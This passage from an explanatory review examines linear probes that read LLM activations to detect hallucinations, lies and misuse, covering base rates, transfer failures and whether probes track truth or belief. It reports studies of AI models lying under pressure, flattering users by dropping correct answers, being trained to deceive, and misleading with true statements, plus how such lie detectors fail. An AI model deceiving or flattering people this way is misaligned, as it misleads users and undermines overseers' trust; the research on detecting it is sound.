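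Obeso and colleagues also tried using the probe to stop bad answers before a user sees them. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, whenever the probe scored any token above 0.5, the system cut off Llama-3.3-70B and said that it didn't know. Without the probe, the model attempted 76.1 percent of the questions and got 27.9 percent of those right. With the probe, it attempted 19.1 percent and got 50.4 percent of those right. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, but right answers also fell by more than half, from about 212 to 96. Obeso and colleagues consider the approach impractical for users who want both accuracy and help.

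### How many of the flags are right?

The usefulness of a probe with 72 percent recall and a 10 percent false positive rate depends on the base rate, which here is the share of entities that are false. Suppose a model's replies contain 1,000 entities and 5 percent of them are false. The probe catches 36 of the 50 false entities, but it also flags 95 of the 950 true ones. Only 36 of its 131 flags, or about 27 percent, are correct.

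In general, with recall r, false positive rate f and base rate π, the share of flags that are right is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

With the same recall and false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is 64 percent when a fifth of the entities are false and only 7 percent when 1 in 100 is. Most flags are right only if more than about 12 percent of the entities are false. A reply with 20 names and dates, all correct, would still get two flags on average. Counting flags would also give the wrong error rate. In the example with 1,000 entities, the probe flags 13.1 percent, although only 5 percent are false.

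AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on the base rate. The base rate is probably lower in ordinary use than in these tests, which ask the model for as many details as possible, and it should fall as models improve. If recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, a better model would make fewer errors, but a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

Rathmayr and colleagues tested a probe on RAGTruth, a collection of replies that models wrote from supplied passages. The probe had to find replies containing anything the passages don't support, which is a test of faithfulness to a text, not truth about the world. Human labellers found unsupported content in 34.9 percent of the test replies. The probe's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are right, was 0.763. On replies from the two models with error rates near 10 percent, it dropped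 to about 0.40. The lower base rate explains only part of that drop. If recall and the share of correct flags were both 0.763 on the full set, and recall and the false positive rate then stayed constant, F1 would be about 0.52 at a base rate of 10 percent, so the probe must also have been worse at judging these two models' replies.

### Are probes better than cheaper methods?

A model computes token probabilities whenever it writes, so measuring confidence from them takes almost no extra computation. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared linear probes with one such measure, the length-adjusted product of an answer's token probabilities, on 500 TriviaQA questions. In all five models tested, which ranged from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, the confidence measure detected wrong answers better than the probe did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.752 for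 confidence and 0.671 for the probe. The paper's text gives the largest gap as 0.157, but the scores in its table differ by at most 0.101.

This comparison puts the probes at a slight disadvantage. Roy and colleagues trained each one on only about 400 questions at a time and used only the activations before the answer and over its first few tokens, whereas the confidence measure covered the whole answer. But they also reported each probe's score at its best layer and position, which inflates the score.

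They see the main use of probes as flagging a question before the model has written anything, when an answer has no output probabilities yet. The signal at that point was modest, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.66 for the models above a billion parameters. They also tried to correct wrong answers by pushing the activations along the probe's direction, but this produced no right answers in any of the seven models they tested. Marks and Tegmark did change a model's verdicts this way, but changing "FALSE" to "TRUE" is easier than recalling a fact, and some of the seven small models may never have learned the right answers.

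Obeso and colleagues' results partly agree with this. On TriviaQA, token entropy also beat their linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B (0.938 against 0.918), though not the version with adapters (0.965). On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe did much better than token entropy (0.948 against 0.842). The advantage of output confidence on short answers may therefore shrink or reverse in larger models. Roy and colleagues tested no models above 7 billion parameters, so they leave that question open. But Obeso and colleagues also trained on far more data than Roy and colleagues did, so model size may not be the only reason the results differ.

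Probes have a clearer advantage on long replies. On LongFact, the best measure based on the models' outputs reached an AUROC of 0.76 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.71 for the larger one, while the linear probes reached 0.85 and 0.87. One likely reason is that token probabilities within a paragraph reflect uncertainty about phrasing as well as uncertainty about facts. Semantic entropy did no better on these replies, although phrasing should affect it less.

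Asking the model also works much better for short answers than for long ones. When Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models whether a sentence from their own reply contained a hallucination, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on TriviaQA but only between 0.58 and 0.68 on long replies. Training the models to answer this question hardly helped.

An outsider can sometimes get token probabilities and self-assessments from a company that keeps its model's weights private, whereas a probe needs the activations. Rathmayr and colleagues avoid this restriction by running the finished reply through a separate, openly available model. They average that model's activations over the reply and train a linear probe on the result. With four such models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.879 and 0.894. Asking the same four models directly whether the reply contained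 anything unsupported gave an AUROC between 0.418 and 0.728, so the activations contained information that was missing from the models' answers. Obeso and colleagues had similar results for claims about the world, with probes that usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of their normal AUROC when applied to another model's replies.

However, much of this performance may not require a large model's activations. LettuceDetect, a much smaller text classifier trained on the same RAGTruth labels, reached an AUROC of 0.864. Its F1 score was 0.792, higher than the best probe's 0.763. Averaging the two detectors' scores raised the AUROC to 0.924 and F1 to 0.820, so each caught some errors the other missed.

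## Do the signals carry over to other subjects, wordings and tasks?

Most of the scores so far come from test data that resembled the training data. In one exception, Obeso and colleagues trained their probe on long factual replies, and it also found errors in medical replies and worked mathematics. Other studies have tested transfer, meaning how well a probe works on a new kind of data without retraining, and their results conflict. Some report a truth direction that works almost everywhere, while others report scores close to guessing.

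### From simple statements to questions and answers

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that probes transferred in a wide range of tests. They trained the probes on plain statements about six topics, including cities, chemical elements and inventors, then applied them to other kinds of text. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low threshold, since random guessing scores 0.5.

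One test checked whether probes trained on affirmative statements also worked when the same facts were stated with a "not". They failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for the version of that model trained to follow instructions. Simple and complex probes did about equally well on the stronger models, so Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the weaker models rather than the probes. They also replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, and the AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The probes therefore depend on something the model learned in training.

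The remaining tests used Llama-3.1-8B. Its probes did better than guessing on statements joined by "and" or "or", on TriviaQA, and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Worked examples in the prompt generally helped, and on MMLU they helped about as much when three of the five examples were wrong. On MMLU, the probes trained on simple statements tended to beat probes trained on MMLU questions.

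As a practical test, Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question and kept those that the probe rated more likely true than false. Accuracy rose from 55.3 to 64.1 percent. Per 1,000 answers, the probe discarded about 159 of the 447 wrong ones and 39 of the 553 right ones. Its training data included no trivia questions, so the signal did transfer, but the probe still kept nearly two thirds of the wrong answers. All the question-answering tests used short answers.

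An informal experiment with Llama-2-13B-chat covered more combinations. It involved about 1,500 linear probes, trained using eight methods, 18 datasets and 10 layers, and each was tested on the other datasets. The best probe recovered about 92 percent of the accuracy achieved by probes trained directly on those datasets. In the middle and later layers, 36 percent of the probes recovered more than 80 percent. But this measure makes weak probes look better than they are. If a probe trained directly on a dataset of true-or-false questions gets 60 percent right, random guessing would get 50 percent right and therefore recover 83 percent of that probe's accuracy.

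### Evidence against transfer

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions from seven datasets and trained a probe on each dataset to predict whether the answer was right. Probes transferred among three general-knowledge datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but mostly failed to transfer between these and questions about biology or arithmetic.

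To find out why, Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a cosine above 0.7, but most pairs were below 0.5. Calling these directions "orthogonal" somewhat overstates how different they are. Two random directions in the main model's 3,584-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so 0.3 or 0.4 would be a considerable overlap. The correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59, so the angle accounted for about a third of the variation in transfer.

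Even a probe trained on six of the tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. The best weighted sum of the six separate directions also fell short, as did a larger network that chose among 16 small probes for each input. But when Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven tasks, it did almost as well as the specialized probes.

They also tried to make up for poor transfer with a cautious threshold, aiming for a probe to approve no more than 30 percent of the wrong answers on a task it had not been trained on. With its default threshold, a probe approved 34 percent on average, and 69 percent or more in a fifth of the tests. Conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold intended to cap the error rate, lowered the average to 25 percent, but the rate was still 47 percent or more in the worst fifth of tests. A stricter version designed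 for multiple tasks lowered the rate to 9 percent, but it approved only 24 percent of the right answers, compared with 52 percent at the default threshold.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found a similar pattern in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each of three question sets, they used 50 labelled questions to compute a direction, the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers. The sets were school science questions, biology questions from MMLU, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In the two smallest models, the cosine between any two of these directions was below 0.15. The science direction failed on TruthfulQA, where using a direction computed from TruthfulQA itself gave the right answer 72 to 81 percent of the time. But the science direction carried over to related MMLU subjects,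 where it outperformed the models' own output probabilities by 6 to 20 percentage points, so a small cosine doesn't rule out transfer.

The results are worst for detectors that look for unsupported content in replies based on a supplied text. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a collection of questions about passages. The table shows the detectors' AUROCs for LLaMA-2-7B. The ReDeEP detector measures how much the model draws on the supplied text and how much on its own stored knowledge.

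| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Classifier on sparse autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's neural network | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Even the RAGTruth scores may have little to do with hallucination. The dataset mixes three tasks: answering questions, summarizing, and turning structured data into prose. LLaMA-2-7B's replies contained hallucinations in 86 percent of the data-to-prose cases but in only about half of the others. Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every data-to-prose reply and nothing else. It reached an AUROC of 0.71 without checking any claims. On the data-to-prose replies alone, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.40, which is worse than guessing. A detector can therefore score well overall by recognizing the task, but this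 doesn't help on a dataset with only one task. The same problem could affect any RAGTruth score that pools the three tasks.

### A spectrum of truth directions

Ying and colleagues try to reconcile these findings by proposing that a model has many truth directions, some of which work across almost all domains, some in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain may pick up a mixture of these directions. If it fails on other domains, the model may still have a more general direction that the probe could not isolate from its training data.

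Ying and colleagues tested this on five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Definitional statements are true by the meaning of their words ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ones state facts about the world, and logical ones follow from inference. Gemini-3-Pro wrote true claims for the first four types and then false versions of them, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset.

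On Llama-3.3-70B, probes scored above 0.95 on the type of truth they were trained on and also did well on the other four types. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts.

Ying and colleagues then built two sets of lies. For the first, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again after a message in which the user claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and named an answer. If the model dropped its original answer for the user's, they labelled the reply a sycophantic lie. For comparison, they used cases in which the user named the model's original answer. These labels record whether the model went against its own original answer, so they measure honesty rather than accuracy.

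The second set, called expectation-inverted, starts by instructing the model to play a dishonest person. A true statement then breaks the instruction, so Ying and colleagues count it as a lie. Probes trained on the five types of truth scored only about 0.55 on both sets. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, meaning that it usually ranked false statements as more truthful than true ones. This is not very surprising, since its training labels treated true statements as lies.

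Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did well on each, including both sets of lies. So a single direction worked in all of these domains, but training on one domain had not found it.

They also isolated the narrow directions by repeatedly training a probe on all domains and removing its direction from the activations. Probes then trained on a single domain, using what was left, were still accurate in that domain but close to chance in others. The narrow directions also had more influence on the model's answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing activations along most of them slightly raised the probability of right answers relative to wrong ones, while pushing along the general direction lowered it.

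### What the angle between two probes can predict

Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine makes truth directions look more different than they are. Nearly all the variation in their data lies along fewer than 200 of the thousands of directions in Llama-3.3-70B's activation space. Two probes can differ greatly along the other directions without this affecting their scores. Ying and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

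cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the directions of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 9 and 0.01, and the probes are a = (1, 2) and b = (1, −2). The probes differ only in the sign of their weight on the second entry, which hardly varies, so they rank statements almost identically. The Mahalanobis cosine reflects this, at (9 − 0.04)/(9 + 0.04), or about 0.99. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, because it ignores how much each entry varies.

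Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising given that the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so any probe whose scores closely follow it must also do well.

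The formula explains why a probe transferred, but it can't predict transfer to an unlabeled domain, because calculating it requires a probe trained on labeled data from that domain.

The same condition applies to joint training. Azizian and colleagues' combined probe failed when they left the test task out of its training and nearly matched the specialized probes when they included it. Ying and colleagues' joint probe had also been trained on labels from every domain in the test, so on this point the two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Joint training can therefore repair a probe only in domains that people can label. To repair one for advice on opening a second shop, someone would need many pieces of such advice already labelled right or wrong.

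Training probes on more varied data may still help them work in domains that the data leave out. Ying and colleagues cite *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), in which probes trained on one dataset were about 25 percentage points less accurate on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly across tasks. They recommend making the training data as diverse as possible, but warn that the resulting probes may still miss new kinds of deception.

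Transfer can also change when a company trains a model further. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on four of the types of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama base models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. In the Qwen models, this difference appeared only with a particular probe-training setting. Since most people use chat models, results from base models may overstate how well probes transfer in the models people use.

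### The same facts in other words

A probe may also fail when a familiar fact is presented in an unfamiliar form. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tested whether such failures come from the probe or the model. The study altered statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish, and then trained new probes on the altered statements. If these probes also score poorly, the model's activations probably separate true from false less well for the altered statements.

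The study put the alterations on a common scale by measuring perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. A model that gives each token in a sentence a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10 on that sentence. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes on a dataset of simple true and false statements started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, and the score fell as perplexity rose. The same happened on three other datasets and, to differing degrees, across all four model families. The score from asking the model whether a statement was true fell even faster.

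Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, had the steepest decline with one type of probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decline was about as steep on questions the model answered correctly in a normal test as on the full set. The comparison between datasets is less reliable, because the paper gives a slope of −1.76 for MMLU in one place and −0.53 in another for what appears to be the same model and type of probe.

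Few users write like Yoda or add punctuation at random, and the study uses these changes only to produce unfamiliar text. Translation is a more realistic change. It lowered the AUROC considerably even though perplexity hardly rose, so monitoring perplexity would not have revealed the problem. Machine translation errors could have caused some of the drop by changing what the statements claimed.

Negation did not make the probes perform worse when they were trained on the negated statements. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* therefore attributes earlier failures to the probes, whereas Bao and colleagues attribute them to the models. Both findings could be right, because a model may separate true from false negated statements along a different direction from the one it uses for affirmative statements. A probe trained only on affirmative statements would then miss the direction that a probe trained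 on negated statements would find.

### Layers, instructions and harder questions

The choice of layer also affects results on negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements about cities. In layers 4 to 10, the probes' AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. Probes in the middle layers handled negation well. The early direction apparently mixes truth with whether a sentence contains "not". The shift between these patterns came at around layer 12, roughly where Bao and colleagues took their activations for this model. Their success on four of the six topics may partly reflect that choice.

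Probes trained on bare statements also did not transfer well when the same statements followed the question "Is the following correct?" A deployed model usually receives a question or an instruction, a format that such probes were not trained on. The study found that including such instructions in the training data can improve transfer between domains.

Its main experiment kept the subject fixed and made the statements harder. All the factual statements depend on knowing which country a city is in, and the easiest ones state only that. Harder ones add a "not", join two facts with "and", or require counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." The hardest ones involve two counts over six cities. A separate series uses equations with one, two or three operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48.

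True and false simple factual statements became separable in the early to middle layers, where probes trained on them scored almost perfectly. Statements involving arithmetic or counting over five or six cities became separable only in later layers. A few extra steps substantially weakened transfer, even though the facts about the cities were no harder to recall. The study concludes that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalling facts and fail when the model has to compute and store intermediate results.

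This limits what we can conclude about advice from a good score on simple facts. Working out whether the first shop's profit can cover both rents for six months takes several sums and comparisons, even with all the figures. Obeso and colleagues' probe did find errors in mathematics, but the model had written out its steps. Errors may be easier to detect in written steps than in a finished statement, where the model has to do the work internally. No experiment here compares the two directly.

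### A probe in everyday use

Companies already run probes on real traffic, but to detect misuse rather than to measure accuracy. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini models, and this work informed probes that Google has put into use. The researchers trained mainly on short prompts, because training on long ones took more than ten times the resources, and found that existing types of probe failed to carry over to long prompts.

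One reason is how a probe combines token scores. Suppose a probe averages them and triggers an alarm when the average is above 0. A harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 5, and harmless tokens each score −1. In a prompt with 20 harmless tokens, the average is 2, so the alarm triggers. If the user pastes the same request into 20,000 harmless tokens, the average falls to about −0.99 and the alarm doesn't trigger. Kramár and colleagues designed a probe that uses the highest token scores instead of an average, so harmless text cannot dilute them.

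The new design helped with long prompts, but wide transfer also required more varied training data. Jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and conversations with several turns remained difficult.

Kramár and colleagues could measure these failures because they had labels for each new kind of prompt. A person who reads a long prompt can usually tell whether it is a request for help with an attack. But whether a claim in a long conversation is true often depends on facts outside the text, so a truth probe could fail in the same way and no one could tell from the conversation.

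## Does a probe read the truth, the model's belief or something else?

When a probe does well on its training data but fails on other data, it has probably learned something other than truth that correlated with it in the training examples. In a dataset of statements about cities, for example, the true statements are also the ones that a capable model believes and that most people would accept. They are the expected answers to a prompt asking for facts, and they look more plausible as text than the false ones. How researchers built the dataset may add another clue, for instance if people wrote the true statements and a program altered them to make the false ones.

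In the invented example below, a researcher trains a probe on the statements about Paris, Denver and whales, then applies it to the one about the Great Wall.

| Statement | Use | True? | Widely believed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France. | Training | Yes | Yes |
| Denver is in Vietnam. | Training | No | No |
| Whales are mammals. | Training | Yes | Yes |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. | New | No | Yes |

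Every training statement has the same label in both columns, so a probe trained on truth would have the same weights as one trained on popular opinion. If the probe gives the Great Wall statement 0.9, that score matches popular opinion but not the truth. Thousands more statements about cities would not show which of the two the probe reads. To find out, the researcher needs statements that are false but widely believed, or true but widely doubted, and someone has to know which are true.

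### Negation, and what would count as a belief

Adding "not" to a statement is an easy way to separate some of these possibilities, because it reverses the truth value and leaves most of the words in place. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA-30b, a larger model, and tested it on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The classifiers were right 81 to 83 percent of the time on ordinary scientific facts but 37 to 41 percent of the time on negated ones, which is worse than guessing. They then added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 percent.

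The researchers concluded that the classifiers had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in slightly different ones. However, they tested only the last layer and two others near the end of the model, and probes in the middle layers of newer models have since handled negation well. Negation therefore looks like a solvable problem, but a researcher who had tested only affirmative statements would have had no reason to suspect that the problem existed.

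In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein argue that for an internal representation to count as a belief, the model should use it, and it should be accurate, coherent and uniform. Coherence means, for example, that the probabilities of a statement and its negation fit together. They expect many structures inside a model to be roughly coherent, so coherence alone can't identify a belief. Burns and colleagues' method, which uses no labels, relies largely on coherence. A representation of popular opinion would also be coherent, since people who accept a statement usually reject its negation.

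Uniformity means that a model represents its beliefs the same way across subjects. If the representation were highly uniform, a researcher could find it in a subject with known answers and then use it to read the model's beliefs in other subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a matter of degree and expect real models to be partly uniform, which fits the mixed results on whether probes transfer between subjects.

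### Clues in the datasets

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested how much of the reported success of hallucination detectors comes from the test data. They ran 22 detection methods on six question-and-answer datasets using Llama-3.3-70B, and repeated the test with a few methods on 11 other models. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains ready-made answers, one right and one hallucinated, so the model doesn't write its own.

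Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed the probe DRIFT to read changes in activations between layers. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, one of the four collections. Their control, which had no access to the model and measured only how similar the wording of the right and hallucinated answers was, reached 0.98. When the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62, a loss of about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

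Some probes still performed well on HaluBench, where the model answers freely. Two that learn from labelled examples, Azaria and Mitchell's design and DRIFT, each averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. Most of the methods that need no labels scored between 0.50 and 0.68 on Llama-3.3-70B.

However, the figures in the paper's text don't match its table. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that the wording control scores about 0.50 on HaluBench, but the table lists 0.77. They also write that all methods score between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table lists 0.39 and 0.78 for two of them. Even if 0.77 is correct, DRIFT's score of 0.915 on Llama-3.3-70B is well above what wording alone can explain. The near-chance results on RAGTruth also conflict with the much higher scores that Rathmayr and colleagues report on that collection. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 of its replies, which is very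 few for a probe like DRIFT with 49,164 inputs, although the same number was enough on HaluBench.

### The answer that the prompt calls for

Even in clean data, truth can be mixed up with what the model is supposed to say. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a game. In the prompt, an access flag is set to 1 or 0, and then someone asks for its value. The model should give the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival.

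A probe trained only on conversations with allies gets the same labels whether they represent the true value or the answer the task prescribes. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposites, so if the probe's scores have an AUROC of *a* for the true value, they must have an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it deceived rivals every time. The probe trained on ally conversations then had an AUROC on rival conversations of 0.006 for the true value and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation read the true value perfectly from the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

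Ordinary validation would not have caught the problem. In a related test on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes trained under different instructions. Both were right on every held-out conversation with an ally, but on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The game is much simpler than real use, and the prompt contains the value, so the successful probe may only have read a copy of it. That probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled deceptive ones, which an auditor may not have. Its success in reading the value also doesn't show that it found what drives the answer. When Jayabahu pushed Gemma's activations along the probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. A stronger push had more effect on a Qwen model, but it could have favoured one answer regardless of the truth.

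### Probes tested on role-play

A model can play a character who believes false things. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, half written as a normal assistant and half in one of 15 roles, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. It then tested eight earlier probes designed to detect truth, lies or deception.

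In this set-up, the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) reveals which answers are false, because every false answer follows a prompt that assigns a role. So von Klinski and colleagues also placed both the true and the false answers after the same role prompt. They built three further tests in which the false answer has some other property that the true one lacks. In one, the false answer is more likely as text. In another, it matches what a character privately believes. In the third, which tests compliance, the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answers are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

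The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for three of the earlier probes, a fourth that von Klinski and colleagues adapted to chat, and their own new probe.

| What the probe learned from | Role-play, separate prompts | Role-play, same prompt | Likelihood test | Character's belief test | Compliance test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True and false facts, adapted to chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
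| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts plus orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below 0.4 on the compliance test, so they usually ranked wrong answers that followed the instruction higher than right answers that broke it. In the example, they would usually rate "[11]" as more truthful than "(13)". The eighth, built from a single question about being deceptive, scored 0.956 on compliance but 0 on the test of a character's belief.

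The new probe is the best evidence that careful training can help. It was trained partly on questions where the system prompt tells the model to answer wrongly, which separates truth from both compliance and likelihood. That makes its perfect scores on the three special tests unsurprising, but it also did best on the role-play answers, which were not in its training data. Other confounders probably remain, since the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 scored almost perfectly on all three special tests but only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same role prompt.

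Even the new probe's success does not show that it reads truth rather than the model's normal belief. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the models answer correctly when acting as a normal assistant, because they wanted to detect departures from what a model normally believes. Truth and normal belief therefore agree on every question in the role-play data, so a probe for either one would get the same score.

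### Lies are harder to label than falsehoods

A researcher has to know what a model believes, as well as what is true, to label its statement a lie. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings designed to make models lie. They asked a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and looked for a contradiction between the answers. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate examples with full information, about 25 percent of the labels changed.

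Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to answer whether they had lied, instead of training probes on activations. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking a model without this fine-tuning. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompting alone.

How well a detector transferred depended on how similar the settings looked. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to do a task with text characters also caught deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help detect lies in role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a role temporarily changes what the model believes. If so, some sincere statements would have been mislabeled as lies.

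*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) addresses this problem by looking for evidence that a model believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues found that this evidence is inadequate for most existing models trained to lie for such tests. They trained 13 new models whose written reasoning shows the hidden belief. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training.

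Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some open models reliably mislead with statements that are not false. For example, a model could mislead the bakery owner by telling her only about second shops that succeeded, and even a perfect truth probe would not flag it.

### When the model is wrong about its own answer

To separate truth from belief, researchers need answers that the model misjudges. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answer mathematics questions and name actors in films. Lu recorded the activations at the end of each answer before asking the model whether the answer was correct. In one example, a model calculates 14 × 14 as 197 and gives a probability of 0.86 that this is right.

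Answers fall into four groups, depending on whether they are right (R) or wrong (W) and whether the model endorses (E) or rejects (J) them. Writing RE for the average activation of answers that are right and endorsed, and so on, Lu computes two directions:

judgement = [(RE − RJ) + (WE − WJ)] / 2

correctness = [(RE − WE) + (RJ − WJ)] / 2

If a model usually judges its answers well, most of the data are right answers that it endorses and wrong answers that it rejects. These two groups differ in both correctness and the model's judgement, so a probe trained to separate right from wrong answers learns a mixture of the two. Right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses show which part dominates. A probe for correctness should score 197, a wrong answer that the model endorses, below a right answer that it rejects, while a probe for the model's judgement should score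 197 higher.

Lu computed a direction from the labels "right" and "wrong" alone, on either mathematics or films, and tested it on the other subject. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that the model rejected (AUROC 0.567 to 0.874). The judgement direction also predicted the model's verdicts on the other subject (AUROC 0.572 to 0.928). The correctness direction predicted actual correctness worse than guessing (AUROC 0.167 to 0.441). Results on MMLU and TruthfulQA were similar.

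This is the most direct evidence that a probe trained on truth may read something closer to belief. But Lu selected questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and kept only confident judgements, so the results don't measure how often such conflicts occur in normal use. The model's verdict may also reflect commitment to an answer it has just given, rather than a belief it held beforehand. The one exception within a single subject was Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, where both directions worked better than guessing and the correctness direction did at least as well as the judgement direction. Some activations may therefore contain information about errors that the model doesn't use when it judges its own answers.

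### What a perfect belief-reader would miss

If a probe reads belief, its value depends on whether an auditor wants to measure honesty or accuracy. The MASK benchmark shows how much the two can differ. Ren and colleagues gave 30 models 1,500 situations with an incentive to lie, such as writing a press statement for a company with something to hide. Among the ten models in their main comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted its own belief least often, in 26.6 percent of cases, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0 percent.

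Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that the amount of computation used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the lie rates may not hold for current ones. The automated scoring also agreed with manual labels in only 86.4 percent of 150 checked cases. Still, a model can become more accurate without becoming more honest. Only the accuracy measurement required an answer key.

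A probe that perfectly read a model's beliefs would therefore be an excellent tool for auditing honesty, but it would miss every factual error that the model confidently believes. For example, it would not flag the 450°F recommendation from the model that Slocum and colleagues trained on false baking documents, because the model believes that claim. Suppose a model makes 100 false claims, of which it disbelieves 20, is unsure about 50 and confidently believes 30. The probe could flag at most the first 70.

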